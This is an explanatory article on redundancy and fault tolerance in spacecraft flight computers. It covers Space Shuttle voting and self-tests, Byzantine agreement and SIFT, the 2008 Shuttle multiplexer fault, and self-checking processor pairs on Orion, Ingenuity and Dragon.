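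Storing the results would have been no easier. Each of the Shuttle's two tape units held eight million 16-bit words, or 128 million bits, and a full log from one computer would have filled a unit in just over eight seconds. Each processor would also have had to check 1.44 million results a second from the other three computers, three times the number of instructions it could execute in that time.

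These figures are high, because many instructions, such as jumps to another part of the program, produce no result worth sending. But even if only a quarter of instructions produced one, each computer would still have needed almost four buses. IBM's engineers rejected finer-grained voting in hardware partly for this reason. It would have required a very fast bus and processors close together, and after the explosion on Apollo 13 the engineers wanted the computers in separate parts of the vehicle.

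### When only two computers are left

After two failures, the two remaining computers can still exchange compare words. If one sends 159 and the other 175, both detect the disagreement and vote against each other. Each then has only one vote against it, but the latch needs two. Likewise, if two channels push an actuator in opposite directions with equal force, the forces balance and the actuator bypasses neither channel until someone resets one by hand.

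To break the tie, the Shuttle used the self-tests that NASA had not wanted to rely on. Built-in circuits and a watchdog timer ran continuously, and the computers ran a further test program after a mismatch. Sklaroff gave the coverage of four combinations of tests for the central processor, excluding memory and power supply. The last column of the table is a separate calculation, explained below the table.

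| Self-tests in use | Coverage | Storage (16-bit half-words) | Processing time | Chance that the pair survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in circuits | 36.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.876 |
| Circuits and watchdog timer | 68.5% | 4 | 0.005 ms | 0.933 |
| The same, plus a test in microcode | 88.7% | 14 | 0.15 ms | 0.970 |
| The same, plus a test in ordinary code | 96.8% | 110 | 1.3 ms | 0.984 |

Microcode is the low-level program that defines a processor's instructions. The test in ordinary code added about eight percentage points of coverage but made processing take almost nine times as long. Sklaroff considered that too long in flight and accepted 88.7% coverage. The full set of tests ran before a computer joined the others, when more time was available and coverage had to be at least 96%.

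The last column assumes that each computer has a probability R = 0.9 of working for the rest of the flight. The pair survives if both work, with probability R², or if exactly one fails and the self-tests identify it. One of the two fails with probability 2R(1 − R), and the tests identify it with probability c, the coverage. The chance of survival is therefore

R² + 2cR(1 − R).

For R = 0.9 and c = 0.887, this comes to 0.81 + 0.16 = 0.97. If c is 0.5, the formula reduces to R, the reliability of one computer alone. Below 0.5, adding the second computer lowers reliability. With only the built-in circuits, the pair survives with probability 0.876, whereas if the crew switched one computer off at random, the other would survive with probability 0.9.

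Sklaroff reached the same threshold of 0.5 with a formula that also allows for false alarms. He then applied it to a typical Shuttle mission that starts with four computers and in which the first two failures are certain to be detected. The self-tests came into play only after those two failures, but raising the coverage of the last pair from 0.5 to 1 made the loss of the whole set 5.5 times less likely.

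He also wrote that never removing a failed computer from the pair is 5.5 times worse than shutting one down arbitrarily. That does not fit his finding that the probability of loss changes linearly with coverage. If the probability is 1 unit at full coverage and 5.5 at half, it must be 10 at zero, which is about 1.8 times 5.5.

### Bringing a computer back

A crew that retires a computer after every transient fault will soon run short of computers. Sklaroff compared never restoring failed computers with restoring them throughout the flight. He calculated that without restoration, the whole set would be lost 16 times as often if transient faults were twice as common as permanent ones, and 60 times as often if they were four times as common.

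Restoring computers continually was impractical, because reloading one and returning it to the set during launch or landing would have taken too much effort at the worst time. But restoring them only while the Shuttle coasted in orbit brought the factors down to 1.6 and 2.8. Coasting accounted for 128 of the 182 operating hours in his model, so the crew would usually not have to wait long to restart a failed computer. He therefore saw no need for automatic restoration and left it to the crew.

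These predictions predate the first Shuttle flight and depend on the assumed ratio of transient to permanent faults. Transient faults did occur in service. Besides the upsets after STS-103 and STS-92, *GPC PRACA History Relating to STS-135 Anomaly* lists one in a processor's local store on STS-71.

### How the computers behaved in flight

NASA first tried the approach on an F-8 fighter with three AP-101 processors. According to Tomayko, the aircraft stayed under control through several computer failures. The Shuttle's first test came in 1977, when a Boeing 747 released the prototype orbiter Enterprise for its first free glide. Computer 2 failed at separation, and the others voted it out of the set. Engineers later reproduced the fault by gently vibrating the computer and traced it to a bad solder joint, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design.

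An IBM engineer told Spector and Gifford that the joint opened and closed under acceleration, so the computer mixed 12 transfer errors with good data. The other computers had to deal with these errors too, and some of their own work overran its time slots. They took about 0.4 seconds, or ten flight-control cycles, to isolate the faulty machine. The crew then switched it off and landed safely. IBM turned the episode into a standard test, called "Free-Flight One", for later software.

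Another computer failed on the ground in 1991. The *STS-40 Space Shuttle Mission Report* lists computer 4's failure to synchronize among the reasons for postponing the launch. Technicians replaced the computer.

The most serious case came on STS-9 in December 1983. About four hours before re-entry, Columbia's crew were turning the orbiter when its thrusters fired and one of the guidance computers crashed. A few minutes later a second one crashed in a similar way, according to ESA's *Spacelab 1 factsheet*. The crew restarted the second. John Young, the commander, let the orbiter drift and put off the landing. The delay lasted about eight hours, according to Spaceline's *STS-9 Fact Sheet*, and allowed time to analyse the failures. Columbia landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California on 8 December.

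Young later testified that activating the backup software at that point would have destroyed the vehicle and killed the crew. If he was right, it was fortunate that the design left that decision to the astronauts.

These failures provide little evidence about how well the compare word works. The computers on Enterprise and STS-40 failed through transfer errors and lost synchronization, and those on STS-9 crashed. Sklaroff designed the sum for a computer that stays synchronized but sends a wrong command, which did not happen in any of these incidents. They are better evidence for the synchronization checks and for having spare computers.

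STS-9 also casts doubt on the assumption that computers fail independently. ESA's factsheet attributes the crashes to a piece of solder that the thrusters' motion knocked loose, which short-circuited the processor board. It does not explain how this affected two computers, but both failed when thrusters fired, and a jolt reaches every computer on board. Young could stop firing the thrusters and wait while in orbit, but he could not have done so during re-entry, when the Shuttle needed constant control.

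## Conflicting messages from one faulty unit: SIFT and the Shuttle fault of 2008

The Shuttle's compare word can identify a faulty computer only if the healthy computers have received the same inputs. In a Byzantine fault, one unit sends different values to different computers, so their inputs no longer match and they can vote out the wrong computer.

Butler gives an example with three input channels feeding three computers, each of which uses the middle value it receives. The two healthy channels deliver 176 and 177 to all three computers, but the faulty one delivers 207 to one computer and 7 to another. The computer with 176, 207 and 177 uses 177, while the one with 176, 7 and 177 uses 176. Both computers have followed the rule and hold a sensible value. But if the third computer also uses 176, the computer that used 177 loses an exact vote on the outputs, even though it is healthy.

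A vote that tolerates small differences avoids immediate trouble. But if the fault persists, the two healthy computers can drift further apart until one of them crosses the threshold, and the system may still remove a healthy computer instead of the faulty one.

### Three units and then four

Suppose unit C must send one bit to units A and B, such as 1 for an open valve and 0 for a closed one. At most one of the three units is faulty, but nobody knows which. If A and B are both healthy, they must use the same value for C. If C is healthy, any healthy unit must use the value C sent.

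The obvious precaution is for A and B to send each other the messages they received from C. The table shows the messages in three situations.

| Situation | C to A | C to B | A's report to B | B's report to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is faulty, C sends 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C is faulty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A is faulty, C sends 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When B is faulty, A receives 1 from C and a report of 0 from B. A must use 1, because C is healthy and sent 1. When C is faulty, A receives the same two messages, so it must use 1 again. Likewise, B receives 0 from C and a report of 1 from A whether A or C is faulty, so it must use 0 in both cases. Therefore, when C is faulty, A uses 1 and B uses 0, although both are healthy.

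A default value does not help. If A used 0 whenever the two messages disagreed, a faulty B could make A ignore a correct 1 from C. Further messages do not help either, because the faulty unit can keep sending whatever would fit the other situation. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that three units cannot solve the problem, however many messages they exchange.

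Adding a healthy unit D changes the result. Suppose C is faulty and sends 1 to A, 0 to B and 1 to D. A, B and D then each forward the value they received to the other two.

| Unit | Received from C | Reports from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 from B, 1 from D | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 from A, 1 from D | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 from A, 0 from B | 1 |

All three use 1. They have to agree because the units forwarding the messages are all healthy, so each ends up with the same three values.

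Now suppose C is healthy and sends 1 to everyone, but B is faulty and reports 0 to A and D. A holds 1 from C, 0 from B and 1 from D. D holds 1 from C, 1 from A and 0 from B. Both use 1, the correct value.

A receives the same messages in these two cases, so even with four units it cannot tell whether B or C is faulty. The extra exchange is enough for the healthy units to agree on which value to use, but it may not identify the faulty unit.

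The same method works for numbers. If C sends three different values to the other units, none of them finds a majority, and they all record a default that means "no valid value". *Notional 1FT Voting Architecture with Time-Triggered Ethernet* (Loveless, 2016) describes such a case with three flight computers whose sensors read 56, 59 and 60. The computer that reads 59 is faulty and sends each of the other two a different number. After the second exchange, both healthy computers record the default for the faulty one and choose 58, halfway between 56 and 60.

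### Why m faults need 3m + 1 units

Pease and his colleagues showed that, without signed messages, a system is guaranteed to tolerate m Byzantine faults only if it has at least 3m + 1 units. Tolerating one fault therefore requires four units, two faults seven, and three faults ten. Their method also requires m + 1 rounds of messages.

The lower limit holds because three computers cannot tolerate one fault. If six units could tolerate two faults, three computers could each simulate two of the six. One failed computer would then corrupt only two simulated units, which the scheme can tolerate by assumption. Three computers could therefore tolerate one fault, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any number of faults m, with each computer simulating at most m units.

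The limit also applies to approximate agreement. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) restated the problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* as one of generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. They showed that getting three generals to attack within ten minutes of each other is as hard as getting them to agree exactly on whether to attack.

Their method also needs many more messages as the number of faults rises. With the minimum number of units, the last round of distributing one value takes 3 × 2 = 6 messages to tolerate one fault, 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 for two, and 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 for three. Units can combine messages, but most practical designs tolerate only one Byzantine fault at a time.

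The fourth unit can be small because it only has to receive values and pass them on, not run the flight program. Butler describes a Draper Laboratory computer in which circuits of about 50 gates, called interstages, do this job. It has three processors and three interstages, electrically isolated from one another so that a fault in one does not spread to the others. Loveless lists the X-38 and X-33 spacecraft projects, the Ares I rocket and the Delta IV among vehicles with similar arrangements, using either four computers or three computers and an interstage.

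Butler cites a 2003 paper by Driscoll for three conditions besides the number of units. To tolerate m faults, the units need 2m + 1 separate paths between them, they must exchange inputs m + 1 times, and their clocks must differ by no more than a known amount. Four computers on a single shared cable would not meet these conditions because they have only one path between them.

### What signatures change

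With three units, B can misreport to A what C sent. A can detect this if C signs its messages, adding data that only C can produce and anyone can check. If C is faulty and signs a 1 for A and a 0 for B, A and B exchange the signed messages and both then have conflicting values signed by C. This shows that C is faulty, so both use the default. If C is healthy and signs a 1 for both, a faulty B cannot produce a 0 signed by C, so A keeps the 1.

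Lamport and colleagues show that signatures allow any number of units to agree on what a source sent, however many of them are faulty. An author's note on the paper by Pease and colleagues gives a more cautious figure of 2m + 1 units for m faulty ones, probably because units that then vote on their outputs still need a healthy majority. By that figure, tolerating one fault takes three computers instead of the four needed without signatures, and tolerating two takes five instead of seven.

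A signature can be simple if it only has to protect against random faults. In the 1982 paper's method, C multiplies its message by a secret odd number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a power of two. If the secret number is 3 and the power of two is 16, the message 5 has the signature 15. To check it, a receiver multiplies 15 by 11, which undoes multiplication by 3 in this arithmetic. The result is 165, which leaves the remainder 5 when divided by 16. If B changes the message to 6, the correct signature becomes 2, and a random fault has a one in 16 chance of producing it. The designer can make this chance as small as desired by choosing a larger power of two. Each message also needs a serial number, or a faulty unit could resend an old message with its valid signature.

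This would not stop a person who deliberately set out to forge messages, for which the signatures have to be cryptographic.

Loveless is sceptical about signatures in flight computers. He writes that many launch vehicles use them so that they need only three computers, which reduces an exchange from 15 messages to eight. But he says the signatures must be at least 60 bits long, which takes considerable computation, and he considers the approach too unreliable for long missions. He also objects that a receiver may not detect an altered message.

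### How a broken circuit sends two messages

A weak signal is enough to make a unit give one value to A and another to B, even without sabotage. Digital circuits represent 0 and 1 by low and high voltages, and a damaged transmitter may produce a voltage in between. One receiver reads it as 0 and another, with a slightly different threshold, reads it as 1. Lamport and his colleagues point out that connecting every computer to the same wire therefore does not guarantee that they receive the same value.

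Check bits may not catch this either. Suppose a transmitter sends the data 101, a fourth bit stuck halfway between 0 and 1, and a parity bit that should make the number of ones even. The first three bits contain two ones, so the parity bit must equal the fourth bit. If the halfway voltage also passes through the circuit that calculates parity, the parity bit will be halfway between 0 and 1 too. One receiver may read 10100 and another 10111. Each word contains an even number of ones, so both receivers accept what they read.

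Loveless calls the equivalent problem in a longer check code "Schrodinger's CRC", after the cat that is both alive and dead. A CRC, or cyclic redundancy check, is a code widely used to detect errors in transmitted data. A marginal signal passes the check at every receiver only if each receiver reads the affected bits in a combination that fits the code, so most marginal signals presumably fail the check somewhere. But then one receiver may reject a message that another accepts, and the receivers still disagree.

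Timing can have the same effect. If a clock sends out a badly worn pulse, two detectors may register it at different moments.

The engineers who built SIFT, an experimental aircraft computer, held that they could ignore a type of fault only if they could prove it was sufficiently improbable. This rule is demanding, but it suits their goal of less than one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. No test programme could run long enough to show that an unusual fault was rarer than that.

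If a system lacks the resources for the full exchange, its designers have to restrict what a faulty unit can do, for example by building each unit to be fail-silent. Hodson notes in *There's A Traitor Among Us* that NASA uses voting on its SLS rocket and self-checking pairs on its Orion capsule.

### SIFT

The problem arose from SIFT, short for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. According to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked the California research institute in 1973 for an experimental computer that could control the safety-critical functions of an aircraft. NASA was interested in fuel-saving airliners that would be too unstable to fly without constant corrections from a computer, so their crews, unlike those of ordinary airliners, could not take over if the computer failed.

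*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a machine built from standard processors, each with its own memory. A processor could read any other's memory but write only to its own, so a faulty one could not overwrite good data elsewhere. An important task ran on three or more processors. Each processor that needed the result read all the copies, over different buses, and took the majority itself, so there was no central voter that could fail.

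To reduce traffic, SIFT voted only at the start of each round of a task, on the data that the round would use. The processors had to work on the same round but could be up to 50 microseconds apart. A brief electrical disturbance would therefore catch the replicas at different points in their work and be less likely to corrupt them all in the same way than if they ran in lockstep.

SRI's engineers first assumed that simple majority votes would be enough. Pease and his colleagues call this assumption naive and say that gradually discovering it was wrong led to their results. SIFT turned out to need the extra exchange for its clocks, for sensor readings and for agreement on the results of diagnostic tests.

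A faulty clock can keep two working clocks from synchronizing by giving them different times. In a common method, each of three clocks read the other two and set itself to the middle value. Suppose that clock A shows 1,010, clock B shows 990, and faulty clock C gives 1,020 to A and 980 to B. A then compares 990, 1,010 and 1,020, and its own time is in the middle. B compares 980, 990 and 1,010, and its own time is also in the middle. Neither clock adjusts, and if C continues to give conflicting times, A and B drift apart until the system fails.

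SIFT used at least four clocks. Each processor read every clock and also looked up what the other processors had read. If D's clock reads 1,000 and D sees C at 1,000, the healthy processors A, B and D have reports of 1,020, 980 and 1,000 for C. No value has a majority, so all three leave C out. The middle of the remaining values is 1,000, and they all set their clocks to it. SIFT also discarded any reading that was too far from at least two others, which excluded a clock that gave every processor the same wrong time.

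SIFT also used software to exclude faulty processors. When a processor found that copies of a result differed, it recorded the error in its memory. A program called the global executive read these records and decided which processor or bus was faulty. It required more than one error, so that SIFT would not retire processors after transient faults. It then changed the table that assigned tasks to processors, so that healthy ones took over the work. The global executive ran on several processors and its decisions went to a vote, like those of any other critical task, so one faulty copy could not exclude a healthy processor.

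*Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Goldberg, Green and colleagues, 1984) explains that five processors can survive two failures by voting alone, and three if the system removes each faulty processor before the next one fails.

SIFT has to remove a faulty processor quickly. Wensley and his colleagues estimated that a main processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, and they assumed pessimistically that a second failure during reconfiguration would bring down the system. With five processors, the chance of a first failure in a ten-hour flight is about 5 × 10 / 10,000, or 0.005. If removal takes t hours, the chance that one of the other four fails in that time is 4t / 10,000. The chance of both is 0.000002 × t, which stays below one in a billion only if t is less than 0.0005 hours, or 1.8 seconds. A system can take longer only if it can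 tolerate two faults at once or has more reliable processors.

While building SIFT, SRI discovered that competition for the shared buses could cause unacceptable delays, so the engineers replaced the buses with direct links between every pair of processors. Hidden hardware faults then delayed the integration of hardware and software until a special team spent five weeks fixing them. The finished computer carried out all its intended functions and went to NASA's Langley Research Center, but its demonstration flight program ran slower than real time.

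The debugging used up the resources for planned tests in which engineers would have injected faults and measured the response. SRI did use an automatic theorem prover to verify the main chain of reasoning from the fault-masking specification to the program code. Such a proof can show that the voting logic is correct, but not how often real faults behave as the designers assumed or how quickly the machine detects them. The evidence for SIFT's logic is therefore strong, but its fault coverage remained largely unmeasured.

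Levitt, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz (1983), in *Distributed Avionic Computers*, put SIFT's practical limit at about eight processors. They also warned that it had no protection against a disturbance that corrupted several processors at once, such as a lightning strike.

### The Shuttle's computers disagree

The Shuttle appears to have suffered a Byzantine fault in May 2008, while technicians were preparing Discovery for flight STS-124. As engineers usually describe it, computer 4 first disagreed with the other three. Seconds later, computer 2 disagreed with all the rest, leaving only computers 1 and 3 in agreement. During troubleshooting, those two also disagreed, so no two computers matched. NASA's failure report would be the authority on the details.

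All four computers were working correctly. The usual explanation for the fault is a cracked diode in a multiplexer-demultiplexer, one of the boxes that passed data between the Shuttle's equipment and its computers. The damaged box apparently sent signals that the computers did not all read the same way.

Under the Shuttle's rule for bad transfers, a computer was judged faulty if it alone reported repeated errors. This suggests how one faulty unit could cause healthy computers to be removed. The rule is sensible when a receiver is broken, but a weak transmitter can produce the same pattern by sending a signal that only one receiver fails to read. Alternatively, all the computers may have accepted the data but read different values, in which case their later commands would also have differed.

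The Shuttle's four computers were enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault under the 3m + 1 rule. But the codes they exchanged after a transfer showed only whether it had succeeded, not which value had arrived. If they had also forwarded the readings to each other and taken a majority, as SIFT did, they could have continued with the same input, even if it was wrong. Redundant sensors could then have dealt with a wrong value.

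### What an outside monitor sees

A runtime monitor outside the voting computers can misread a signal just as the computers can. Suppose C sends a weak signal, which A, D and the monitor read as 1 and B reads as 0. B's next command then differs from the others. The monitor repeats the calculation with its own reading, gets the same answer as A and D, and flags B, although the fault is in C.

A full log of everything the monitor received would not correct the mistake, because a replay would start from the same value of 1. To find the fault in C, an engineer would have to know what B received.

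So the monitor needs each computer to report the values it received. If each of four computers sends one 32-bit value to the other three, and each recipient reports what it received, that makes 12 reports, or 384 bits. At the Shuttle's rate of 6.25 exchanges a second, this is 2,400 bits a second, a tiny fraction of a full log.

Even with these reports, the monitor may be unable to identify the faulty unit. If A and D report receiving 1 from C but B reports 0, either C sent conflicting signals or B is misreporting. The monitor can safely narrow the fault only to B, C or the link between them. Later disagreements may narrow it further. If A is the one that differs next time, and the value again came from C, then C is probably faulty. A transient fault may disappear before a second disagreement occurs.

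NASA's Copilot is a language for writing small monitors of this general type. An engineer describes how a stream of data should behave, and Copilot translates the description into a C program that runs in a fixed amount of memory. This makes the monitor practical to run in flight, but it can check only the values it samples.

A monitor that acts on its findings needs to agree with the computers about which of them are faulty. Butler stresses that all healthy components, including any processors in the actuators, must agree on which computers to ignore, because otherwise different parts of the craft would follow different commands. Loveless warns that healthy computers can disagree about which computers are faulty after comparing their commands, because they exchange those commands only once. A monitor that relies on one computer's result may therefore get a different answer than it would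 have got from another. In Loveless's design, a device that must agree with the computers receives data over at least three separate paths and uses the majority value.

Butler also advises against letting one component switch off another automatically, because a fault in the shutdown circuit could remove a healthy computer. An outside monitor with that power could disable the craft by itself, so it is safer for the other computers to treat its report as one more input to their vote.

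## Orion and Ingenuity: processors checked in pairs

The Shuttle and SIFT found a faulty computer by comparing it with several others, and it could keep sending wrong commands until they removed it. A self-checking pair makes the comparison inside the computer. Two processors run the same program on the same inputs, and the unit releases an output only if they agree. Engineers call such a unit fail-silent because it sends nothing when its processors disagree. The rest of the craft then has to handle missing commands, which is much easier than handling wrong ones.

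NASA's Orion capsule carried four astronauts around the Moon on the Artemis II mission in April 2026. It has two vehicle management computers, each with two flight control modules, according to NASA's *Avionics and Software*. Each module contains a self-checking pair of processors, so eight processors run the flight software in parallel, as Logan Kugler explains in a *Communications of the ACM* article excerpted in *Artemis II’s Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026).

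The number of pairs doubled during development. *Avionics System Architecture for NASA Orion Vehicle* (Baggerman, 2010) showed one pair in each box, and an uncrewed test flight in 2014 used two flight computers. *Orion spacecraft's avionics designed for reliability in deep space* (Cole, 2015) reported that the next flight would have four flight computers. Honeywell adapted these computers from one it had built for the Boeing 787. They use the PowerPC 750FX, a commercial processor released in 2002. Radiation can cause errors in such processors, and Orion's designers rely on the pairs to limit the effects.

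### One upset, step by step

If a particle strikes module 1 while Orion is firing a thruster, one of the module's processors might calculate a burn of 40 milliseconds while the other, with a flipped bit, calculates 296. The module compares the two outputs bit by bit and withholds both because they differ, so it doesn't need to identify the correct one. Baggerman's early design cut off only the mismatched command, but according to NASA, a module in the finished computers stops all its outputs and resets.

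The thruster still gets its command, because all four modules calculate and send commands all the time, each as if it alone were flying the capsule. The commands go to the power and data units, which operate the valves, thrusters and heaters. Matthew Lemke, who managed Orion's avionics for NASA, told Cole that these units follow a priority table, using the command from computer 1 if it arrives and otherwise the one from computer 2. Kugler describes the same rule continuing down to the fourth module. When module 1 stops sending commands, the thruster fires for the 40 milliseconds that module 2 has already calculated.

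After its reset, module 1 no longer has current information about the flight, so it gets the capsule's position and status from the other modules and rejoins them within 22 seconds. It doesn't need a log of its past calculations because the healthy modules have up-to-date results. Under the priority rule, the power and data units then use its commands again.

As Lemke describes the table, a power and data unit that received 40 from module 1 and 50 from the other three would use 40. The unit therefore does not choose by majority vote, although the headline of TechRadar's *We can lose three computers and still ride through* says the computer votes "on every move". HotHardware's *NASA Built A Computer For Artemis II That Can't Fail* reports that Orion does vote inside its memory, which stores data in triplicate and takes the majority at each read. This corrects a flipped bit before the program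 uses it, so the module does not need to fall silent.

When a pair falls silent after a mismatch, one flipped bit takes a healthy processor offline along with the faulty one and stops every program on the module. In a 2014 note in Tech Briefs, Honeywell engineers described how the pair can recover without stopping when the mismatch comes from a shared resource, so that only the program using that resource is disturbed. They needed a solution because the processor design they were reusing stored its programs in commercial flash memory, which had no space-rated equivalent.

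### Losing three modules in 22 seconds

Kugler's article also includes a widely repeated claim from an Orion engineer named Uitenbroek, who told him that "we can lose three FCMs [flight control modules] in 22 seconds" and continue safely on the last one (quoted in A Learning Day's *Artemis II fault tolerance*, 2026). The figure matches the time NASA gives for a module to reset and rejoin, so he probably meant that three modules could fall silent before any of them returns. He was describing what the design can survive, not an event on Artemis II. In the quoted passage, he doesn't say whether the claim is based on analysis or a test.

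A deliberately pessimistic calculation shows how much depends on the restart. Suppose radiation silences each module once an hour on average, independently of the others. The chance that a particular module falls silent in a given 22-second period is then about 22 / 3,600, or 0.0061. One of the four falls silent four times an hour, and the rate at which the other three all follow within 22 seconds is

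4 × 0.0061³ ≈ 0.0000009 per hour,

or about once in 125 years. For any two of the other three to follow, the rate is 4 × 3 × 0.0061², which is about once in 93 days. With only two modules, as on the 2014 test flight, both would be silent at once about every three and a half days. And if silent modules never restarted, the last of the four would stop after just over two hours on average.

Real upsets should be much rarer than this for most of a mission. NASA says the four modules let Orion keep flying and firing its thrusters through the Van Allen belts, where radiation is most intense, but it does not say how many modules fell silent on Artemis II.

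The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the modules fail independently. If three modules did fail within 22 seconds, a shared cause would be more likely than three unrelated particle strikes, and the same cause could well stop the fourth. Orion carries a different computer with separately written backup software for that situation.

### The same inputs at the same moment

Like the Shuttle's computers, the two processors in a pair produce outputs that match bit for bit only if they use the same data at the same point in the program. Otherwise, the module stops sending output even though nothing is wrong with it.

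Part of the solution is to run programs on a fixed timetable. Each program has its own area of memory and a time slot that recurs at regular intervals. According to Baggerman, the programs are separated this way so that a fault in one cannot disturb the others. The timetable also ensures that paired processors reach the same calculation at the same time.

The data must also arrive on schedule, which ordinary Ethernet can't guarantee. Loveless explains in *On TTEthernet for Integrated Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Networks* that devices on such a network send messages whenever they have something to send. When two messages need to leave a switch through the same port, one has to wait, and how long depends on the other traffic. In a simple switch with a single queue at each input, this waiting limits throughput to 58.6% of capacity under evenly spread traffic. If the queues overflow, the switch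 discards messages.

Time-triggered Ethernet avoids the conflict by scheduling critical messages in advance. A planning tool gives each device time slots in which to send, and engineers load the schedule into every device and switch. Because no two scheduled messages use the same port at the same time, their travel time varies by less than a microsecond.

All the devices need a common clock to follow the schedule. At regular intervals, certain devices each send a message when their own clocks reach a set time. A switch averages the arrival times and sends the result back. For example, if three messages arrive 10, 13 and 16 microseconds after a reference time, the average is 13. The device whose message arrived at 10 has a clock that is three microseconds fast, so it sets its clock back by three microseconds. The device whose message arrived at 16 sets its clock forward by the same amount.

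Less urgent data uses the remaining time. One class of messages has guaranteed delivery but less exact timing, and another, for things such as crew video calls, has no guarantees. The longest ordinary Ethernet message is 1,538 bytes including overhead, and takes 12.3 microseconds to send at a billion bits a second. If a video message of that length were still being sent when a scheduled slot began, it could delay the scheduled message by up to 12.3 microseconds, more than 12 times the permitted variation. To prevent this, a switch can hold back any message that might run into the slot. Switches can also block a broken device that transmits constantly, so that other devices can still use the network.

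This regularity let Orion's designers put everything on one network and save weight, but any change to the network requires a new schedule. Eger (2013), in *NASA MPCV Use of Ethernet*, reports that Lockheed Martin assessed about 30 technologies for the network. His diagram for the first flight to the Moon shows three parallel networks with a total of 18 switch cards and 46 device interfaces. Critical data travels over all three, and one intact copy is enough. Lockheed Martin's avionics director told Cole that the network had no bit errors on the 2014 flight, which is encouraging, although the flight lasted only four and a half hours.

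The same network can keep whole flight computers synchronized. In 2015, Loveless and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center used it in a simulated launch abort where a backup computer had to take over without skipping or repeating a command. In a later presentation, Loveless proposed using it for all data exchange between flight computers, which would remove the need for separate links like the Shuttle's.

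### Two pairs or one group of four

Four processors can form two self-checking pairs or one voting group, like the Shuttle's computers. The table assumes that the voting group removes a faulty processor after identifying it, and that no processor restarts.

| Situation | Two pairs | One group of four |
|---|---|---|
| One processor fails | Its pair falls silent and the other pair's commands are used | The other three outvote it |
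| A second processor fails later | Commands continue only if the second failure is in the silent pair | The remaining two outvote it |
| Two fail in the same cycle, with different errors | Commands continue only if both are in the same pair | Two agree, which is short of a majority |
| Two fail in the same cycle, with the same error | If they are partners, a wrong command gets out; if not, both pairs fall silent | Two against two, with no majority |
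| All four receive the same wrong input | Not detected | Not detected |

For permanent faults, the voting group makes better use of the hardware. If each processor works for the whole mission with probability R, a pair works with probability R², and at least one of two pairs works with probability

1 − (1 − R²)² = 2R² − R⁴.

For R = 0.9, the two pairs have a 0.964 probability of working. The voting group works as long as at least two of its processors do, provided that processors fail one at a time, so its probability is 0.996. It is about a tenth as likely to fail as the two pairs. Orion's eight processors, arranged as four pairs, have a 0.999 probability of working.

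The extra processors make the system simpler. In a voting group of four, each processor must send its output to the other three, making 12 transfers per comparison, and all four must have identical inputs. With pairs, only the two partners have to match exactly. They can sit side by side and compare every output over short connections, while the pairs sit far apart. The Shuttle's engineers could not achieve this separation with fine-grained voting. No downstream component needs to count votes. A small difference between pairs would not raise an alarm, although the command could jump when the craft switched from one pair to another.

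Pairs also limit the damage from a Byzantine fault inside a module, because a faulty processor can't send anything unless its partner agrees. But if the comparison circuit gets stuck reporting agreement, the module works normally until one of its processors makes an error, and then sends that error out. A designer can reduce this risk by using two comparison circuits and testing them regularly with deliberate mismatches.

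NASA chose voting for the SLS rocket that launches Orion. The rocket has three flight computers, and at least two must work at all times, according to NASA's *SLS (Space Launch System) Avionics*. International Business Times' *Boeing Provides SLS Software Test Beds to Nasa* reports that each computer contains three processors, which vote on an answer before the computer releases it. The three computers then compare their answers.

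Flight length may explain part of the difference. The SLS computers fly the rocket for about eight minutes, which suits voting in groups of three, and a vote masks a transient fault without taking a computer out of service. Orion flies for days and has time to restart a module. NASA reports no avionics hardware problems on the first SLS flight in 2022, so that flight provides little evidence of how well the voting handles a real fault.

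### Ingenuity

The Ingenuity helicopter on Mars used two pairs of processors. It could not wait for instructions from Earth, because radio signals take minutes to arrive and the helicopter was unstable without constant control. *Mars Helicopter Technology Demonstrator* (Balaram, Canham and colleagues, 2018) describes a design limited to 1.8 kilograms, which ruled out anything like Orion's boxes.

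Ingenuity's most powerful processor was a Snapdragon 801, a smartphone chip that tracked ground features in camera images to estimate the helicopter's speed. Two microcontrollers made for cars kept the helicopter stable. Each had two cores running in lockstep, executing the same instructions together while a circuit compared the two cores on every clock cycle. A radiation-tolerant field-programmable gate array connected the microcontrollers to the sensors and motors.

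This chip sent both controllers the same clock signal and data. Both ran the flight-control program, but only one was in charge. If the two cores in that controller disagreed, it sent an error signal to the chip, which switched to the other controller and turned the faulty one off and on again. The chip also stored the controllers' critical data and loaded it back into the restarted controller.

Ingenuity's second controller had to be running already because the helicopter corrected its attitude 500 times a second. That left two milliseconds for each correction, far too little time to start a computer.

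On Ingenuity, the decision to switch controllers depended on one chip, whereas each of Orion's power and data units makes its own choice. If that chip had failed permanently, the helicopter would have been lost even with two working controllers. The designers therefore chose a more robust part than the others and triplicated its critical storage elements as far as space allowed. They also monitored the current in each subsystem, because a particle can trigger a short circuit that clears only when the power is turned off. For such a small aircraft, protecting one chip well was probably a better use of weight than duplicating it.

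The smartphone processor had no duplicate. If it produced a plausible but wrong speed, both controllers would receive the same number, and all four cores would compute the same wrong correction.

Aerospace America described the same three-level arrangement in service in 2023. By then, Ingenuity had outlasted its planned demonstration and survived a Martian winter, which is good evidence that commercial parts can work on Mars with this kind of protection. Its survival does not show how often the controllers had to switch.

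### Dragon's slow return

SpaceX's Dragon also used self-checking pairs, much like Orion's modules. John Muratore, SpaceX's director of vehicle certification, told Aviation Week that each of the three flight computers consisted of two computers checking each other. In October 2012, one flight computer dropped out and had to reboot because its two computers disagreed.

Up to this point, Dragon behaved as Orion would. But Orion's modules rejoin by themselves, while someone had to start the synchronization of Dragon's rebooted computer. Synchronization copies memory from the computers still running. SpaceX had practised this many times on the ground and did it routinely when starting the computers. NASA declined SpaceX's offer to synchronize the computer because explaining the procedure to all the space station's partners would have taken too long.

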